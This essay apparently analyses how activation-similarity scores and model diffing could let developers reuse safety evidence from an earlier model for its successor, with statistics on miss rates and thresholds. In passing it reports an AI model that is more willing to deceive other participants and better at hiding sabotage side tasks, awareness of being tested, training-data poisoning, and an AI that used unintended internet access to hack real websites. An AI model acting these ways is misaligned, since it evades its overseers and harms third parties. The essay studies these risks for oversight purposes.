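A more direct test would use natural changes that developers already know about. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Anthropic suggests that its tool might have flagged this change before release, but it has not reported testing this. A fair trial would give reviewers the versions before and after several such updates, along with pairs that had no known serious problem. Reviewers would then try to identify what had changed without seeing later reports.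 The miss rate for subtler changes could still be higher, because the known cases are those that users or developers managed to notice.

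## Using similarity evidence in an argument from an earlier model to its successor

Anthropic already uses its experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones, and its published reasoning shows where a similarity score might fit. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be consistently pursuing dangerous goals. One reason was that the model was "sufficiently similar to Claude Opus 4.5 in its training and its capabilities", and wide use of Opus 4.5 had revealed no warning signs of such goals.

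Anthropic cautioned that arguing from an earlier model to its successor is "not a fully general form of argument". The developer needs experience with a model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable than the new one. The developer must also have actively looked for warning signs during that experience and found no significant ones. Even then, someone could have poisoned the new model's training data. Much of Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4.6 rests on continuity, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) pointed out, and that continuity may not last.

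Outsiders cannot fully check how similar the two models are, because Anthropic redacted part of its comparison to protect intellectual property. A score based on activations might help, since a company could publish one without revealing much about its training methods.

Some behaviors changed despite similar training. When told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. It was also significantly better at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when prompted to. Anthropic discovered both changes by testing Opus 4.6 itself.

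### Anthropic's thresholds for reusing an argument

In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on applying its argument to a later model. Several include numbers:

| What changes | When the argument comes into question |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Almost any new fine-tuned model needs at least a partial new audit. The exception is a small patch that uses under 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and should not change relevant behavior. |
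| Amount of training | At least 5 times the reinforcement learning episodes of the previous covered model, or pretraining gains equivalent to 5 times the compute |
| Reasoning ability | A gain over Opus 4.6 worth at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| Sabotage tests | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 |
| SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage | A score above 60% |
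| Oversight | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing in a high-risk setting |

None of the conditions sets a threshold for similarity between activations. The 5% exemption comes closest to a limit on how much a model may change, but it is based on the amount of training rather than the training's effect on the model. Anthropic itself notes that "small amounts of finetuning can significantly impact alignment behavior".

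The limit on reinforcement learning also moves with each release, because it is measured relative to the previous covered model. If two successors in a row each used four times as many episodes as the model before, neither would reach the limit, but the second would have used 16 times as many as the original. The reasoning threshold avoids this problem by always using Opus 4.6 as the reference. A similarity threshold would need a fixed reference for the same reason.

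A successor that meets the conditions needs less testing, but it still needs some. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it had built Claude Opus 4.1 in a way that should keep its behavior close to Opus 4's, so it ran only a lightweight audit using an automated auditor, its published misalignment benchmarks and SHADE-Arena. It did not extend the argument to Sonnet 4.5, which was more capable, or to Haiku 4.5, because both models were more aware of being tested.

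Later system cards also compare models mainly by capability and behavior. Claude Opus 5 was an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic based its risk argument on a comparison with Fable 5. It reasoned that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties" and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on measures such as resistance to misuse. It did argue from what was inside the models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this was a trivial case. Anthropic expected their alignment to be similar because the two were the same underlying model.

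Anthropic has also compared a model's internal features at different stages of its training. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first in which Anthropic used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios "grew more salient during training". Researchers then suppressed the relevant features, and misaligned behavior increased in some cases. A developer could likewise use an internal difference between two releases to design a behavioral test.

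These documents describe one company's practice, which other developers may not share. Anthropic does expect to use internal comparisons more. In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, it predicted that progress in model diffing would make it harder for a model with poisoned training data to reach deployment. It also warned that its assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", because alignment depends heavily on the details of fine-tuning.

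Even similarity in capability depends on how one measures it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely in an internal model called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepted this conclusion, "assuming Model 2 is like other Claudes in this". Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on one capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

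### What a similarity claim should specify

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this definition from the Ministry of Defence in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). The claim "The two models have similar representations" does not yet support a safety case, because it specifies neither a behavior nor a use. The table gives a hypothetical claim specific enough for a reviewer to check.

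| Element | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The successor helps with weapons requests no more often than its predecessor, which did so in 1 case in 1,000 |
| Layers | Layers 16, 20 and 24, chosen before anyone computes a score |
| Comparison inputs | 5,000 weapons requests and 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, scored separately, with activations recorded during the answers as well as the prompts |
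| Measure | Normalized Procrustes distance and the shift in the average activation, with published code |
| Baseline | 20 fine-tuned copies of the predecessor that passed full behavioral tests |
| Controls | 30 copies trained to help with weapons requests more often, each paired with a copy trained on the same requests but with safe answers |

The claim needs to give the behavior as a rate, because a successor that helps with such requests ten times as often has changed even if it still usually refuses. Choosing the layers and measures in advance matters because applying two measures to 40 layers gives 80 scores, and an analyst could report whichever looks best. The Procrustes distance is calculated after subtracting each model's average activation, so the claim includes the shift in that average separately.

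Suppose the developer considers a distance unusual if it is larger than all 20 in the baseline. If the new pair is harmless and otherwise comparable with those 20, each of the 21 pairs is equally likely to have the largest distance, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 baseline pairs. The copies should have had a similar kind and amount of training to the successor. Otherwise, the successor may look unusual only because it had more training. The copies may also have rare problems that their behavioral tests missed.

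Controls are needed because a small distance is evidence only if the method would have produced a larger one after a harmful change. AISI similarly argues that a red team's failure to break a system's safeguards counts as evidence only if there is reason to think the team was capable and motivated. For a similarity measure, the reason to trust a small distance has to come from tests on known changes. The copies trained on safe answers show whether the method detects the harmful change or merely the extra training on weapons requests.

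A developer should also decide on these elements well before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment and neglecting the rest of a system's life. It points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. The same criticism applies to a similarity score computed just before release. The developer could instead set the threshold before training, measure checkpoints during training, and review the claim whenever the model gets new tools or users.

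### How much a high score should change a reviewer's mind

The value of a high score depends on how much more often it occurs in harmless pairs than in harmful ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a successor has a harmful change. A high similarity score occurs in 95% of harmless pairs and 90% of pairs with a harmful change. These are invented figures, but fine-tuned versions of a model often score close to 1 even when their behavior has changed. Among 1,000 such successors, the results would be:

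| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No harmful change | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

Of the 945 successors with a high score, 90 have a harmful change. A high score therefore lowers the reviewer's estimate of the probability of a harmful change only from 10% to about 9.5% (90/945). A low score is more informative, raising the estimate to about 18% (10/55).

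To lower suspicion from 10% to 1%, a high score would have to occur in fewer than 9% of harmful pairs, rather than 90%. With more scores of the current quality, reaching 1% would take 45 independent high scores, and scores from neighboring layers of the same model are far from independent.

Controls with planted changes show how often a method misses a harmful change. Suppose that it flags all 30 of the control models in the hypothetical claim. Its miss rate m could still be above zero, because a method with that miss rate would flag all 30 with probability (1 − m)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

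m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The miss rate could therefore be as high as 9.5%. (This matches the reviewer's remaining suspicion in the previous example only by coincidence.) With that miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, finding nothing would be strong evidence, lowering a 10% suspicion to about 1.1%.

However, the limit applies only to changes like the planted ones. Suppose a real harmful change has only a 50% chance of resembling them, and the method misses 80% of other changes. The overall miss rate is then about 45%, and finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to 5%. Planting more changes of the same kind would tighten the 9.5% limit but would not help the developer estimate the 80% miss rate.

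### Reusing old evidence or triggering new tests

A developer could treat high similarity as a reason to reuse the predecessor's evidence and skip some tests. It could also treat low similarity as a reason to run more tests. Both uses may involve the same score and threshold, but their mistakes have different consequences. If the score stays high despite a harmful change, the first use removes a test that might have found the change, while the second leaves the ordinary tests in place.

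The table compares the two policies for 1,000 hypothetical successors, 100 of which have a harmful change. In this hypothetical case, ordinary tests find 80% of harmful changes whatever the similarity score, and extra tests find half of the harmful changes that ordinary tests miss. The weak score is the one from the earlier example. The better score is low for 90% of successors with a harmful change and 5% of those without one.

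| Policy | Weak score: test rounds | Weak score: harmful changes missed | Better score: test rounds | Better score: harmful changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score and test every successor | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Reuse: test only low scorers | 55 | 92 | 135 | 28 |
| Alarm: test every successor, then retest low scorers | 1,055 | 19 | 1,135 | 11 |

With the weak score, reuse avoids almost all of the testing but misses more than four times as many harmful changes, and the alarm has little effect, good or bad. With the better score, reuse becomes reasonable if tests are very expensive. The alarm then nearly halves the number of missed changes with 13.5% more testing, though it will help less than this if the score and the behavioral tests tend to miss the same changes.

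The correlations measured so far between similarity and behavior are too weak for a developer to assume it has the better score. Without evidence from its own controls, a developer therefore has a stronger case for treating low similarity as a warning that behavior may have changed than for using high similarity to skip tests.

Still, the case for reusing evidence is serious. Without reuse, every successor would start with almost no record, because a developer cannot recreate months of public use before each release. Some evidence, such as expert attempts to elicit dangerous behavior, also takes a long time to collect. If a small patch leaves the relevant activations almost unchanged and a lightweight audit finds nothing new, repeating all of that work may be a poor use of reviewers' time. Anthropic made a similar judgment about Opus 4.1, though on other grounds.

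Reuse becomes riskier when a developer repeats it. Even with the better score, 10 of the 865 high scorers (about 1.2%) have a harmful change. If a developer released ten successors in a row based on such scores, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful change would be about 11%. Comparing each successor with the last version that had a full set of tests would at least prevent small changes from accumulating unnoticed. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, Anthropic's interpretability team likewise described model diffing as a comparison with "a previously deployed model", whose behavior people would have been able to observe.

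#### Reviewing only what changed

Model diffing can save effort without relying on a high similarity score alone. Anthropic compares it to software review, in which programmers approve an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of auditing a million. A diff can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic describes its tool as a screen that flags thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter. Reviewing 2,000 features for five minutes each would take about 170 hours, which is feasible for a major release.

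Unlike a software diff, which lists every changed line, a model diff can leave out a change in behavior. Programmers still run tests after reading a software diff, because a small edit can make unchanged code fail. A model diff is therefore better for deciding where to look first than for declaring the rest of the model safe.

#### Where the successor goes beyond experience

A deeper objection to reusing the predecessor's record is that it contains little about the new situations where the successor's behavior matters most. Developers release new models because they can do more, and users then give them longer tasks and more access. Even if both models had identical activations on a new kind of task, that would show only that the successor resembles a model nobody had observed doing that task.

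Greater capability can also increase risk even if propensity stays the same. A model that occasionally works around a security restriction becomes more dangerous if it gets better at it. Anthropic's conditions account for this by treating large gains in reasoning or sabotage ability as reasons to revisit the argument. In its pilot report, Anthropic also said that without experience of similar models, it would want more evidence from model internals that Opus 4 was not hiding its abilities. Similarity to a predecessor would be of little use in that situation, because there would be no well-understood predecessor to compare with Opus 4.

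The objection applies less to an alarm, which doesn't depend on the predecessor having behaved well. An unusual difference on a new kind of task is a reason for further testing. But an alarm cannot detect a problem that both models share. Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic would always notice such problems, citing an evaluation in which the company's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. If a predecessor's record omits a serious problem, a very similar successor is likely to have the same problem and still receive a reassuring similarity score.

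### Training models to score as similar

If a high score made approval easier, developers would have a reason to train for it, for example by penalizing activations that differ from the predecessor's on the comparison inputs. This training might also preserve more of the predecessor's behavior, but the score would no longer be independent evidence that it had. If every successor then scored high whether or not it had a harmful change, a reviewer who thought there was a 10% chance of such a change before seeing a high score should still think so afterward.

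Choosing among versions by their score can cause the same problem without such a penalty. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a successor, all with the same harmful change, and releases the one with the highest similarity score. With the better score, each version has a 10% chance of scoring high. If those chances are independent, at least one of the 20 will score high 88% of the time. A reviewer should therefore know how many versions the team tried and whether it used the score to choose between them.

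In 2025, Anthropic reported that it did not directly train models against its automated monitoring systems, and developers could adopt the same rule for similarity scores. They could also withhold the final comparison inputs and layers from the training team, although researchers who know roughly what a reviewer will measure may still optimize for it. If a developer uses a similarity penalty in training, it should train the control models with the same penalty. If the method still flags the planted changes in those models, it remains useful, at least for changes of that kind.
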